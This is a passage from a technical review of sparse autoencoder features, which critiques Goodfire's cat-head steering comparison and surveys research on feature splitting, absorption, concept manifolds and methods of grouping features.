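| Scale | Multiply a factor's strengths everywhere ($W$) | Doubling the cat changes patch 2 from (3, 2, 2, 0, 0) to (6, 4, 4, 0, 0) |
| Re-weight | Change a factor's feature weights ($H$) | Lowering the weight of cat eyes from 3 to 1 changes patch 1 from (6, 4, 4, 0, 0) to (2, 4, 4, 0, 0), and changes the other cat patches too |

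The first four tools change where a factor is and how strong it is, while the last changes what it depicts. Goodfire demonstrates re-weighting on a boat, making it look less like a sailboat and more like a ship with large sails.

After an edit, $WH$ is a new table of feature values, which the SAE's decoder can turn into activations. The tool injects activations from the canvas into the model, but Goodfire does not give the formula for this step, so it is unclear whether they replace the model's own activations or are added to them.

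The public version of the tool uses the written prompt only to set the style. Goodfire had experimented with open-ended prompts, but the prompt and the canvas could conflict in unintuitive ways, and users preferred the restricted version. The canvas also works without a prompt. An empty prompt is best for an experiment, because the word "cat" then can't contribute to the result. Goodfire does not say what prompt, if any, it used for the cat's head.

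If the user paints a factor at one strength over a region, every patch in the region receives the same mixture of features, including those for the cat's eyes. Yet the result can be a single head rather than eyes in every patch. The rest of the network must therefore arrange the parts, and the factor only has to supply the right features.

### The cat-head comparison

Goodfire published two images side by side. It painted the first with a factor it calls "cat head" and got a full cat's head. It painted the second with only that factor's top feature and got what it describes as a "creature". Goodfire concludes that factors can capture important interactions among many features, which are lost if we pick only the most prominent one.

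Goodfire says it might have preferred a single "cat head" feature. It lists the nine narrower cat features that the SAE learned instead: 4443, 10155, 2548, 4419, 6517, 3149, 2824, 10151 and 8906. It doesn't say which of them represent cat eyes, face fur or face close-ups, which is the top feature, or what their weights are. We therefore can't calculate the cosine between this factor and its top feature, or the factor's effective number of features.

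The images show that this top feature did not paint a cat's head under the settings Goodfire used. They are weaker evidence that no single feature could. The feature with the largest weight in a factor isn't necessarily the best at painting the concept, so another cat feature, perhaps one for close-ups of faces, might have done better. Goodfire says only that no single feature "seems" to represent a full cat's head, and does not explain how it searched.

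An interaction between features is also hard to infer from the two images. Suppose that one feature adds eyes, another adds fur, and a viewer recognises a cat only when both are present. The blend would then produce a recognisable cat when neither feature could alone, even if each feature had the same effect in the blend as on its own. To find an interaction, Goodfire would have to paint with each feature separately and check whether its effect changes in the blend.

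The cat's head is probably not typical. A single feature dominates many of Goodfire's factors, and for those, painting with the top feature alone should usually give nearly the same result as painting with the blend. Goodfire does not report how many factors are like this. It presumably chose the cat's head because the contrast was clear, which is reasonable when launching an art tool, but we can't use the example to estimate how often a blend is necessary.

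Chance could also have affected the result. A diffusion model paints a different picture from different starting noise, and Goodfire published only one picture for each condition, although it had used three per feature when labelling the features. With different noise, the top feature might paint a recognisable cat's head, or the blend might fail to. Goodfire also did not score the two pictures, so the comparison depends on the viewer's judgement of what counts as a cat's head.

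Finally, Goodfire shows the results of using one feature and the full blend, but nothing in between. The head might need only two features or it might need dozens. If two are enough, a user could pick them by hand and would have little need for NMF.

### Did both get the same push?

The most serious problem is that Goodfire does not say how strongly it applied the top feature. One simple method is to keep the top feature's weight and set the others to zero, but this also weakens the push. In the five-feature example, with decoder directions at right angles, the cat factor has length $\sqrt{17} = 4.12$ and its top feature alone has length 3, so the push is 27 per cent weaker.

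The difference grows as the blend becomes more even. Take nine features with a weight of 1 each. If their directions are at right angles, the blend has length 3 and any one feature has length 1, so the push falls by two-thirds. If the directions partly agree, with a cosine of 0.25 between each pair, the length of the blend is:

$$\sqrt{9 + 72 \times 0.25} = 5.2$$

One feature is then 81 per cent weaker than the blend. Features for different parts of a cat might well overlap like this.

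The mismatch could also go the other way, because Paint With Ember lets users paint with single features and may apply them at a standard strength larger than the top feature's share of the blend. An odd creature could result if the feature is applied too weakly, leaving the model to fill in most of the picture, or so strongly that it distorts the picture.

### How to separate the mixture from the push

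A fair test would give both directions the same length. Let $f$ be the factor's direction and $d_t$ the decoder direction of its top feature, and define:

$$u_{\text{blend}} = \frac{f}{\lVert f \rVert}, \qquad u_{\text{top}} = \frac{d_t}{\lVert d_t \rVert}$$

The experimenter then adds one of them, $u$, to the activation $x_p$ of each patch $p$:

$$x'_p = x_p + \alpha\, M_p\, u$$

Here $M_p$ is 1 in the painted region and 0 elsewhere, and $\alpha$ is the size of the push. The experimenter tests both directions with the same region, empty prompt and set of starting noises, over a wide range of $\alpha$, because the best value for one direction may be too weak or too strong for the other. People who don't know which direction produced each picture then judge whether it shows a cat's head.

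| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The top feature does as well as the blend at the same $\alpha$ | The original push was too weak or too strong |
| The blend works over some range of $\alpha$, and the top feature never does | The mixture matters |
| The top feature works, but only at a much larger $\alpha$ | The top feature is enough, but the blend is more efficient |

The blend and the top feature can have different effects even at equal length. A scoring method used by Surkov and colleagues helps with this. They measured how much an intervention changed the original image and, separately, how well the result matched a description of the intended edit, and compared methods across many strengths and numbers of features. One could likewise compare how cat-like the pictures are when the blend and the top feature have changed the image by the same amount.

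A few more conditions would show what matters in the blend. The experimenter could paint with the two, four and eight largest features, keeping the total length the same, to see when the head appears. Painting with each of the other cat features alone would test whether Goodfire's choice of the top feature was unlucky. A blend of unrelated features with the same weights would test whether adding more features makes pictures look more complete in general.

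Each factor is specific to one image, so the test should use several pictures of cats and fit a new factor to each. It should also cover other concepts, chosen before anyone sees the painted results, including some where one feature dominates. With ten conditions, eight strengths and 50 starting noises, each factor would need 4,000 images, which is feasible with a model that can generate an image in one step.

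### Later work

The materials for such a test are public, because Goodfire offers the SAE for download on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, but no independent replication of the cat-head comparison seems to have appeared. Goodfire's research index, which runs to June 2026, lists no later title that mentions Paint With Ember. In February 2026, the company announced in a notice added to an older post, *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, that it had deprecated its SAE demo interface and API (which let other programs use its SAEs). The notice does not mention Paint With Ember.

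Goodfire has since grouped SAE features using other methods. In *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* (2026), it clusters features of the language model Llama 3.1 8B by when they are active. Goodfire reports clear success but doubts that processing a finished SAE's directions is the most efficient approach, and says it is developing new designs.

One such design appeared the following month in *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), which learns groups of directions during training. It uses the same block, down.2.1, but in the related model SDXL. Nick Cammarata, lead author of the Paint With Ember post, is a co-author. The paper uses the groups to steer pictures of pretzels, hats, men and cups of coffee. It also shows a picture of a rabbit in which one SAE feature picks out the ears and another the face, much like the division Goodfire reported for cats. It mainly compares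 the learned groups with single SAE features, so it does not test whether an NMF factor paints better than its own top feature.

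## Theory: why a concept may have no feature of its own

Goodfire's SAE has a feature for the Oval Office but apparently none for a cat's head. The image model may represent a cat's head in a way that no single direction can match. Or the SAE may have split the concept across several features, where another SAE would have used one. Both are plausible, because the training loss rewards an SAE for splitting some concepts and merging others.

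### How sparsity divides a concept

Suppose a model represents three breeds of cat: Siamese, Persian and Bengal. The activation for each breed is the sum of a direction $g$, which all cats share, and a direction $s_1$, $s_2$ or $s_3$ for the breed. All four directions have length one and are at right angles to each other. This is a simplification. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that a general concept and its special cases do tend to lie at right angles in a network's activations, but that the special cases can overlap with each other.

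An SAE could learn any of these dictionaries for the three breeds:

| Dictionary | Features needed | Active per cat | Sum of feature values | Squared length lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average cat | 1 | 1 | 1.15 | 33% |
| Cat in general, plus what is special about each breed | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| One feature for each breed | 3 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

An SAE with room for only one feature does best if that feature represents the average cat. If it has room for three, it can give each breed its own feature and reconstruct them all without error. A dictionary with a general cat feature is just as accurate, but it takes up more entries, activates more features and has a larger sparsity penalty. So as the dictionary grows, narrower features replace the general one, which is called feature splitting.

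*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes splitting in terms of sets. The narrow features together cover roughly the same inputs as the broad feature and overlap very little. Sparsity also keeps the overlap small, because inputs in the overlap would activate several features at once.

Splitting can be helpful. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a feature for the word "bank" in any sense might split into one for "investment bank" and one for "river bank".

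Feature absorption is harder to notice, because the general feature stays in the dictionary but doesn't activate on some examples of its concept. Suppose the data contain ordinary cats, with activation $g$, and Siamese cats, with activation $g + s_1$. The SAE could learn the directions $g$ and $s_1$, and use both for a Siamese. Or it could learn $g$ and the combined direction $(g + s_1)/\sqrt{2}$, and use only one feature for each cat. Both options reconstruct every cat perfectly with two dictionary entries, but the second is sparser. It requires the "cat" feature to stay off for Siamese cats, which is possible if the feature's encoder has a negative weight on $s_1$. Someone who looks at the pictures that activate this feature will see only cats, and may not notice that one breed is missing.

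In a top-k SAE, the limit of $k$ active features per patch favours features that combine concepts. Suppose that $k$ is 2 and a patch shows a Siamese cat lying on grass. Separate features for cat, Siamese and grass would exceed the limit by one, but a combined "Siamese cat" feature and a grass feature would fit within it.

The standard test case for absorption is spelling. As Barez and colleagues explain, a feature for words that start with S may be inactive on "short" because a feature for that word is active instead. Zhang and colleagues looked for such gaps in SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. In one top-k SAE with $k = 40$, the feature for tokens that start with S missed 682 of them, and a feature for the fragment "st" absorbed 306 of these. The general feature usually had a positive score on the tokens it missed, but it stayed inactive because the SAE keeps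 only the 40 highest-scoring features for each token.

Absorption may often be a partial overlap between two features, rather than a special case taking over from a general one. In their results, almost none of the absorbing features were strictly narrower than the feature they absorbed from, and about half of the tokens that activated them didn't start with the letter at all. For instance, the "st" feature was also active on "estanding".

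### A concept made of parts

Sparsity can also favour a single feature for the whole concept. The earlier cat factor has weights of 3 for cat eyes, 2 for face fur and 2 for face close-up. If the three always occurred together in those proportions, the SAE could replace them with one feature along their combined direction. If their decoder directions were at right angles, that feature would have a value of 4.12, while the three separate values add up to 7. The SAE would also need two fewer dictionary entries and have two fewer active features whenever the concept occurred.

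Sparsity alone therefore can't explain why a sparse autoencoder would have separate features for the parts of a cat's head instead of one for the whole head. The parts must also occur separately or in varying proportions. They probably do in an image model, because a cat's eyes and ears can fall on different patches, and fur also covers the rest of the cat.

Dictionary size then has the opposite effect from before. Suppose there are ten kinds of eyes, ten kinds of fur and ten kinds of ears, which combine freely. An SAE can describe all 1,000 heads with 30 features for parts, three of them active at a time, or with 1,000 features for whole heads, one active at a time. A small dictionary has room only for the parts, but a larger one with the same sparsity pressure can shift towards features for whole heads. So a missing feature for "cat" might appear in a smaller dictionary, while one for a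 particular kind of cat's head might appear in a larger one.

A fixed non-negative blend suits this kind of concept well, especially if the parts occur in similar proportions across pictures. NMF can find the blend if enough patches contain several of the parts.

### A concept with variants

The three breeds are different, because a cat is normally only one of them. A blend can still be useful. Adding the three breed activations gives:

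$$(g + s_1) + (g + s_2) + (g + s_3) = 3g + s_1 + s_2 + s_3$$

In the blend, the shared direction $g$ adds up, while the breed directions point different ways. The blend's cosine with $g$ is 0.87, compared with 0.71 for any one breed feature. With $n$ variants, the cosine is $\sqrt{n/(n+1)}$, or 0.95 for nine. Steering towards a cat of no particular breed should therefore work better with the blend than with its top feature alone, even at equal steering strength.

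NMF has little chance of finding this blend. If one patch shows each breed, the table of feature values has one non-zero entry in each row and each column:

$$V = 1.41 \times \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The best single factor accounts for only a third of the sum of squares. A factor that blends all three breed features and a factor containing only the Siamese feature both achieve this, so the fit gives no reason to prefer the blend. With three factors, the fit is perfect and each factor contains a single feature.

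The weights would have to come from somewhere else. A researcher could label pictures of cats and average the features that respond to them, or group features with similar decoder directions (the breed directions here have a pairwise cosine similarity of 0.5). A smaller dictionary might also bring the general feature back.

### A concept that varies continuously

Some concepts, such as temperature and hue, vary continuously instead of having separate parts or variants. The activations for such a concept may lie along a curve or a curved surface, called a manifold. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, give examples from the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The days of the week lie around a circle, years along a helix, and colours on a bowl-shaped surface. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for one day to the average for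 the next, the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly. The curve therefore affects the model's behaviour.

A fixed blend of features represents a circle poorly because it has only one direction. Changing the factor strength only moves the activation along that direction, so the blend can reach at most one point on a circle centred on the origin. Blending can even be worse than using the top feature alone, because the features can cancel. Four features that point north, east, south and west add up to zero if their weights are equal. If the centre of the circle is away from the origin, the blend may keep that offset, which might mean "some day of the week" without indicating which, whereas the top feature would produce a definite day.

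The weights have to change from point to point to represent the whole circle. Several factors with separate strengths can do this, but then the concept is the group of factors, not any one of them.

Bhalla and colleagues ask when an SAE does this efficiently. They say that it captures a manifold if one small group of features reconstructs every point on it to within a given error. The group may be no larger than $D$, the number of dimensions of the flat space that contains the manifold. A circle lies in a plane, so $D = 2$. Their theorem requires three things:

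- The dictionary contains $D$ features whose decoder directions span exactly that flat space.
- The SAE reconstructs points on the manifold with an error of at most $\lambda$.
- The decoder directions overlap so little that the cosine between any two, ignoring its sign, is at most $\mu$, where

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2D - 1}$$

The $D$ features alone then reconstruct the manifold with an error of order $\lambda$. The limit on the cosine is 1/3 for a circle and 1/7 for a shape that needs four dimensions.

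The theorem assumes that the right features are already in the dictionary, so it does not show that training will find them. The proof also replaces the trained encoder with an ideal procedure for choosing features. The limit on overlap applies to every pair of features in the dictionary, and Barez and colleagues think that high overlap is probably unavoidable in language models. The proof also allows feature values of either sign, but an SAE's values can't be negative. With non-negative values, two features at right angles reach only a quarter of a circle centred on the origin, and covering the whole circle takes at least three features.

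When an SAE does not capture a manifold, Bhalla and colleagues expect one of two patterns. In "shattering", each feature is active only on its own stretch of the curve. In "dilution", several features are active at each point, and the set changes gradually along the curve. For NMF, shattered features are like features for different breeds of cat, since they are rarely active together. Diluted features are active with their neighbours on the curve but not with more distant features, so NMF might find a factor for each stretch.

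They first tested these ideas on artificial data in 128 dimensions. They built 48 manifolds of eight types, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, and made each data point by adding points from four of them. They then trained top-k SAEs with 512 features and values of $k$ from 3 to 25. Capture was best near $k = 4$. With fewer active features, the SAEs shared features among unrelated manifolds, and with more, they used many redundant features for each manifold. Sparsity alone can therefore change whether a concept has a compact group of features.

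For Llama, Bhalla and colleagues used nine continuous concepts and five types of SAE, with 32,768 or 65,536 features. They mostly set the number of active features to 64, 128 or 256. For each concept, they added features one at a time, choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. Reconstruction kept improving well beyond $D$ features, so on average the SAEs did not capture the concepts compactly. For the concept of years, many features responded to the last digit, so they became active every ten years, and others carried information about the decade.

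This is good evidence that SAEs spread continuous concepts over many features, although the main result is an average over concepts and SAE types, so it could hide exceptions. The implications for steering are less clear. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that steering with one feature is often brittle because it pushes the activation off the manifold, but they did not test this, since their steering experiments used averages of activations instead of SAE features.

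They call grouping features after training "a workaround, not a solution", because many features respond to a mixture of values, which blurs the pattern of co-activation. A cat's head varies continuously in angle and size, but we don't know whether it is this kind of concept, because their study covered only a language model.

### Many concepts, many features

The three cases so far start with a concept and look for its features. Zhang and colleagues also work in the other direction. They define a concept as a set of inputs and treat each feature as the set of inputs on which it is active. A feature matches a concept when the two sets are identical. One concept can overlap with many features and one feature with many concepts, so there may be no matching pairs.

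Zhang and colleagues examined 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. For each letter of the alphabet, they took the smallest feature that was active on 70 per cent of the tokens starting with that letter. This feature matched the letter in only 5 per cent of cases. The feature for B was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and most of these features seemed to respond to a particular letter near the start of the token. That concept is coherent, but a researcher would not think to look for it.

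The same may be true of the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 argument by Nick Cammarata, of the Paint With Ember team, that the neuron detects a single shape common to both. Whether a feature has one meaning therefore depends partly on the concepts we have words for.

Combinations of features can be much more specific than single ones. A dictionary of 10,240 features contains more than 52 million pairs, so a model's concepts could easily outnumber the features that describe them. Zhang and colleagues study combinations in which every feature must be active. In a standard SAE, each feature draws a flat boundary through activation space and is active on one side of it. They prove when such boundaries can separate a concept from all other inputs:

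- One feature is enough exactly when the smallest convex region around the concept does not touch the smallest convex region around everything else.
- Several features are enough exactly when the smallest convex region around the concept does not touch any of the other inputs.

A cluster of points surrounded by other clusters fails the first condition but can meet the second. In a two-dimensional test with such a cluster, the best single feature had an F1 score of 0.405. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed examples and false alarms.) Requiring seven features to be active together raised the score to 0.887, even though none of the seven was specific to the cluster.

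These combinations require every feature to be active, whereas an NMF factor is a weighted sum, so one strongly active feature can make it strong even when the others are inactive. This difference was important in the sparser SAEs, where requiring a second feature often lowered the score because each feature covered a different part of the concept and few inputs activated both. A sum would keep the inputs that activate only one of the features, but it would also let in every input that activates only a broad, unspecific feature, which the stricter combination excludes. The theorems show that several features can identify a concept that one cannot, but they don't show that a non-negative weighted sum can.

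### Would another SAE have the feature?

The cat's head may well have no feature simply because of how Goodfire trained its SAE. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues offer good support for this view. They trained SAEs with many dictionary sizes and levels of sparsity, and tested them on 15 concepts (ten classes of photographs and five levels of star rating for reviews). With standard SAEs, 13 of the 15 concepts scored best with several features. But when they included top-k SAEs, 12 of the 15 had their best score overall with a single feature, so most of these concepts did not inherently need a combination. However, these scores measure detection rather than steering.

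In one SAE, a single feature identified one of the artificial clusters perfectly. In another, the best single feature scored 0.475, and it took three features to reach 0.996. The data were identical, so the difference must come from the dictionary.

Several choices can affect the outcome:

- **Sparsity.** For Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and colleagues measured how often a general feature was active when a narrower one was. As they allowed more active features, this rose from 41 per cent to 91 and then 99 per cent. Absorption faded, but by the end the features were broad enough to cover several concepts.
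- **Training data.** Zhang and colleagues also trained SAEs on photographs without any tench, a freshwater fish. Combinations of features learned from other classes could still partly detect it.
- **The encoder.** Costa and colleagues designed an SAE that chooses one feature at a time, subtracts its contribution and then looks for the feature that best fits what is left. On artificial data with a known hierarchy, it recovered general and specific concepts that the other SAEs they tried could not represent faithfully.
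- **Chance.** Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features stay the same when researchers retrain an SAE from different random numbers.

Sparsity is an obvious suspect in Goodfire's case, with only about ten active features per patch.

Bhalla and colleagues found that individual features differed a lot between their SAEs, but that the features active on a given manifold together described nearly the same shape in each SAE. At least for continuous concepts, then, changing the SAE may only divide the same concept into different features.

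These tests could help to separate the two explanations:

| Test | Result if the model's representation is the cause | Result if the SAE is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Train a linear classifier to detect cats' heads from activations | It fails on many heads | It works well |
| Train SAEs with other sizes, sparsity levels and starting numbers | None has a cat-head feature | Some settings produce one repeatedly |
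| Add many more pictures of cats to the training data | Little changes | A cat-head feature appears |
| Examine how activations vary between cats' heads | They fill a curve or several dimensions | They lie mostly along one direction |

Training a linear classifier takes the least compute of these tests and is the most decisive if it fails. A standard SAE feature is itself a linear classifier, since it compares a weighted sum of the activation's entries with a threshold. So is a BatchTopK feature once a fixed threshold has replaced the selection of the largest feature activations in each batch. If no linear classifier can detect cats' heads, then no SAE of these types can have an accurate feature for them. Such a feature is possible if a linear classifier succeeds, but the sparsity penalty may still favour splitting it into several features.

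When comparing many SAEs, researchers should choose each SAE's best feature on one set of pictures and score it on another. Otherwise a large dictionary will seem to contain a cat-head feature just because it has more features to choose from.

Which features of a single trained SAE are active together can also help identify the kind of concept. Features for parts of one object should often be active together, features for variants should rarely be, and features on a curve should overlap with their neighbours but not with features further away.

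## Observation: which features belong together in trained autoencoders

Researchers have looked for groups of features in many trained SAEs, but they disagree about what shows that two features belong together. The main candidates are being active at the same time, having similar decoder directions, going with similar words and playing the same role in a computation. These can conflict even in a tiny example. Suppose that an SAE produces one set of feature values for each picture, and that we have four features and two pictures:

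| Picture | Siamese | Persian | Cat eyes | Sofa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siamese cat on a sofa | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Persian cat on a sofa | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

As in the earlier example with breeds, the decoder directions of the two breed features have a cosine of 0.5. All other pairs are at right angles. The groups then depend on the method:

| Way of grouping | Result |
|---|---|
| Active on the same pictures | Cat eyes and sofa |
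| Similar decoder directions | Siamese and Persian |
| NMF with two factors | Siamese, cat eyes and sofa; Persian, cat eyes and sofa |
| A person looking for cat features | Siamese, Persian and cat eyes |

The cat-eyes and sofa features are always active together, but only because both cats happen to be on sofas. The two breed features mean nearly the same thing but are never active together, because neither cat is both breeds.

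More pictures would help NMF separate the sofa from the cats, but not the cat eyes from the breeds. If we add a picture of each breed without a sofa and one of an empty sofa, three factors fit the table exactly: Siamese with cat eyes, Persian with cat eyes, and sofa alone.

### Features that are active together

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for groups in SAEs for two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. They recorded which features were active on each token and scored every pair by its Jaccard similarity:

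$$\text{Jaccard}(i,j) = \frac{n_{ij}}{n_i + n_j - n_{ij}}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of tokens on which feature $i$ is active, and $n_{ij}$ is the number on which features $i$ and $j$ are both active. If one feature is active on 100 tokens, another on 80 and both on 60, their similarity is 60/120, or 0.5. If the second feature is instead active on 10,000 tokens, including all 100 of the first feature's, the similarity is only 0.01. Without dividing by the number of tokens on which either feature is active, the few features that are active on very many tokens would seem to belong with every other feature.

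They then linked pairs of features whose similarity was above a cut-off, which they raised until no cluster had more than 200 features. Only a small fraction of features ended up in clusters. The cut-off was chosen only to limit cluster size, so a feature outside every cluster may still be related to others, though less strongly.

A comparison with chance does not depend on the cut-off. Two independent features that are each active on 1 per cent of tokens should coincide on one token in 10,000, or about 205 times in a sample of 2.05 million. Clarke and colleagues found many pairs that coincided much less often than expected by chance, and some that coincided more often.

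They studied GPT-2 Small with seven dictionary sizes, from 768 to 49,152 features, or 1 to 64 times the size of an activation. Co-activation became rarer as the dictionary grew. This is partly because the number of active features per token levelled off at about 30, less than one in a thousand of the largest dictionary. But pairs that activated together more often than chance would predict also became rarer, and clusters became smaller. A possible explanation, given earlier for whole cats' heads, is that a larger dictionary has room for combined features, such as "red circle".

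Sparsity had a similar effect. In Gemma-2-2B, clusters were smaller on average when fewer features were active per token. Goodfire's dictionary is 8 times the size of an activation, well within the range that Clarke and colleagues tested. But it has only ten active features per patch, while the layer 12 Gemma SAEs they describe average between 22 and 445 per token. If image models behave the same way, NMF may find relatively few strong combinations of features in Goodfire's SAE.

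Some clusters look like concepts built from several features. One in Gemma-2-2B responds to the word "of" in phrases about amounts. It has a feature for "some of" and another for "all of", and both are active on "most of". Activation shifts from the first feature to the second as the phrase changes from "many of" to "almost all of". An NMF factor fixes the ratio between its features, so NMF would need at least two factors to represent this shift.

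Other clusters reflect ambiguity. GPT-2 Small has features for different uses of "how", and several are active on phrases such as "how I train you", which could be part of a question or a statement. A combination of these features might represent uncertainty between meanings rather than a concept with parts.

Clusters can also contain variants. In GPT-2 Small, one cluster has a feature for each day of the week and an eighth that is active on any day written without a space before it. The Monday and Tuesday features are active on different tokens, but they are in the same cluster because each is linked to the eighth feature. On its own, the eighth feature seems to be another feature for Tuesday.

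But links of this kind are unreliable. A similar cluster for months omits May, although the SAE has a feature for May. In Gemma-2-2B, a cluster for number words covers "two" to "ten" but not "one". Clarke and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect number words, and the feature for "one" was closer to the classifier's direction than any other feature. But this feature was rarely active with the others, and they suggest that feature absorption may be the cause.

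These examples came from inspecting clusters by hand, so they do not show how often a cluster is meaningful. Clusters in Gemma-2-2B were generally harder to interpret than those in GPT-2 Small. Most features in the inspected clusters also made sense individually, which weakens the case for always treating a cluster as a unit.

### Separating parts from company

Correcting for how common each feature is does not solve the problem of the cat and the sofa. Suppose that, of 10,000 pictures, 200 show a cat, 300 show a sofa and 120 show both. Only about six would be expected to show both by chance, and the Jaccard similarity is 0.32, so the link looks strong.

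Bhalla and colleagues tried to separate features that represent the same concept from features whose concepts merely appear together. They used the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active and −1 if it is not, and $h_i$ accounts for how often the feature is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the link that remains between two features after accounting for all the others. For example, if cat eyes often occur with face fur, and face fur with sofas, then cat eyes and sofas will also occur together, but their coupling can be close to zero because face fur explains the link.

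This removes indirect links, but not all accidental ones. If cats and sofas tend to appear together in the data, at least one cat feature will keep a positive coupling with the sofa feature. Co-activation alone isn't enough to distinguish this coupling from one between two parts of a cat.

The Ising model is more clearly helpful for variants. Features for different variants are active together less often than chance would predict, so their coupling is strongly negative. Bhalla and colleagues therefore treat strong couplings of either sign as evidence that features belong together. NMF can't use the evidence from negative couplings, because it builds factors from features that have large values in the same rows.

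Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures for grouping features, using nine features from Llama 3.1 8B, three each for colours, days of the week and temperature. The measures that separated the three concepts most clearly were Ising couplings and a simpler one, the probability that one feature is active given that another is. The cosine between decoder directions and the correlation between feature values both failed. The test was small, and they had chosen all three concepts because they vary continuously. They then applied the Ising model to a whole SAE without any labels. It recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements.

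### Features with similar directions

In 2024, researchers tried grouping features by direction in CLIP, a model that links images with text and that many image generators use to interpret prompts. CLIP represents a whole picture as one vector, with 1,280 entries in this case. Their SAE had 81,920 features, of which about 26 per cent were never active. A typical picture activated about 60 features.

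Several of these features often seemed to represent the same thing, such as a cat. The researchers argued that the cat features were not redundant, because each captured a nuance of the subject. They found that sparser SAEs had fewer features per concept and that these features were more generic, but reconstruction was worse. Zhang and colleagues saw the reverse in Gemma-2-2B, where features became broader when more of them could be active, so it is hard to predict whether a sparser SAE would have a feature for a whole cat's head.

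To group the features active in one picture, they used spherical k-means. This method scales every decoder direction to length one and puts directions that point roughly the same way into the same cluster. Features with larger values count for more. The researchers tried several numbers of clusters and chose the largest for which every cluster $C$ had enough total activation:

$$\sum_{i \in C} z_i \ge \tau$$

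In the earlier patch of a cat in the grass, the values of cat eyes, face fur, face close-up, grass and green are 3, 2, 2, 5 and 1. A cat group would total 7 and a grass group 6. If $\tau$ is 5, a third group is impossible because three groups would need at least 15 and the values add up to 13. If $\tau$ is 3, cat eyes could become a separate group. With this rule, the number of groups depends on the picture, but the researcher still has to choose $\tau$, much as an NMF user has to choose the number of factors.

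The researchers edited pictures by changing each group of features as a unit. They said they chose samples they expected to be interesting, so we can't tell from their examples how often the groups are sensible.

Another team clustered the whole dictionary at once, using decoder directions alone. They used HDBSCAN, which groups points in dense regions and classifies the rest as noise. It left more than 90 per cent of features unclustered in every layer of Gemma-2-2B, and about 65 per cent even in the best layer of GPT-2 Small.

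The clusters it did find were often easy to recognise. One had 17 features for compass directions, and another had about seven for days of the week along with one for "yesterday". But a third had features for different meanings of the word "side", so features with similar directions don't always share a concept either.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measures how much the features in a cluster overlap. It clusters the decoder directions of published SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, then counts how many dimensions account for 80 per cent of the variation within each cluster. Typical clusters had 2.18 times as many features as dimensions in GPT-2 and 1.67 times as many in Mistral-7B. Ten directions at right angles would give a ratio of 1.25, because eight dimensions are enough to reach 80 per cent. The clusters were therefore more compact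 than a set of directions at right angles, though this is partly because the method selects similar directions.

Feature clusters can be useful even when their sizes are very uneven. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) clustered GPT-2's features into a few large groups and many tiny ones. The parts of activation space these groups covered scored better than those from the other baseline methods.

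### Direction or co-activation?

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues that decoder cosine is the right measure of whether two features are redundant. According to the paper, features can have similar activity patterns because of the sparsity constraint rather than a shared meaning, whereas similar decoder directions show that they contribute the same thing.

*Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that high decoder cosine similarity does not show that two features are active on the same tokens or that one influences the other. Two features can also jointly activate a third in a later layer even if neither has a similar direction to it.

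These positions are compatible because features can work together without being redundant. If two features are redundant, either can replace the other, and blending them adds little. The parts of a cat's head are useful in a blend because they contribute different things, so their directions may be far apart. High cosine similarity is therefore better evidence that features are variants or near-duplicates, while co-activation is better evidence that they are parts of the same thing.

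The design of the SAE can make similarity of direction a less reliable guide to which features are active together. *From Flat to Hierarchical* explains that standard SAEs push all features towards right angles to stop them interfering with each other. The paper's own SAE, which picks features one at a time, can keep closely aligned features as long as they are not active on the same input. In such a dictionary, the features with the most similar directions may be the least likely to appear in the same NMF factor.

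### Grouping by words and labels

In *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, Girrbach and Akata (2026) group features by the words associated with them. They train an SAE with 3,072 features on vectors that each represent a whole document or picture. For each feature, they learn which words tend to appear when it is active, using machine-generated captions for pictures. They average the embeddings of these words (vectors that place related words near each other), giving more weight to words with a stronger link to the feature. They then use k-means to merge features with similar averages into any chosen number of topics.

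A language model judged the results in two ways. It rated how closely a topic's top 20 words were related, from 0 to 100, and it tried to spot an intruder among five of those words. Random guessing would find the intruder about 17 per cent of the time. A third score measures diversity, the average distance between the words of different topics. The table gives the scores for merged SAE features, with the best score from any of eight other topic models in brackets:

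| Data and number of topics | Intruder found (%) | Relatedness | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, 50 | 54.3 (44.6) | 77.3 (70.2) | 3.67 (3.87) |
| Text, 500 | 40.5 (31.8) | 71.2 (59.6) | 3.57 (3.70) |
| Images, 50 | 42.6 (42.3) | 85.1 (80.4) | 3.70 (3.94) |
| Images, 500 | 36.5 (31.1) | 84.4 (74.1) | 3.53 (3.83) |

The merged features gave topics that were more coherent, especially when there were many topics, but slightly less diverse. The coherence scores somewhat favour this method, since it merges features with related words and the judge then checks whether the words are related. The comparison is also between whole topic models, so it doesn't show that grouping features by words is better than grouping them by co-activation.

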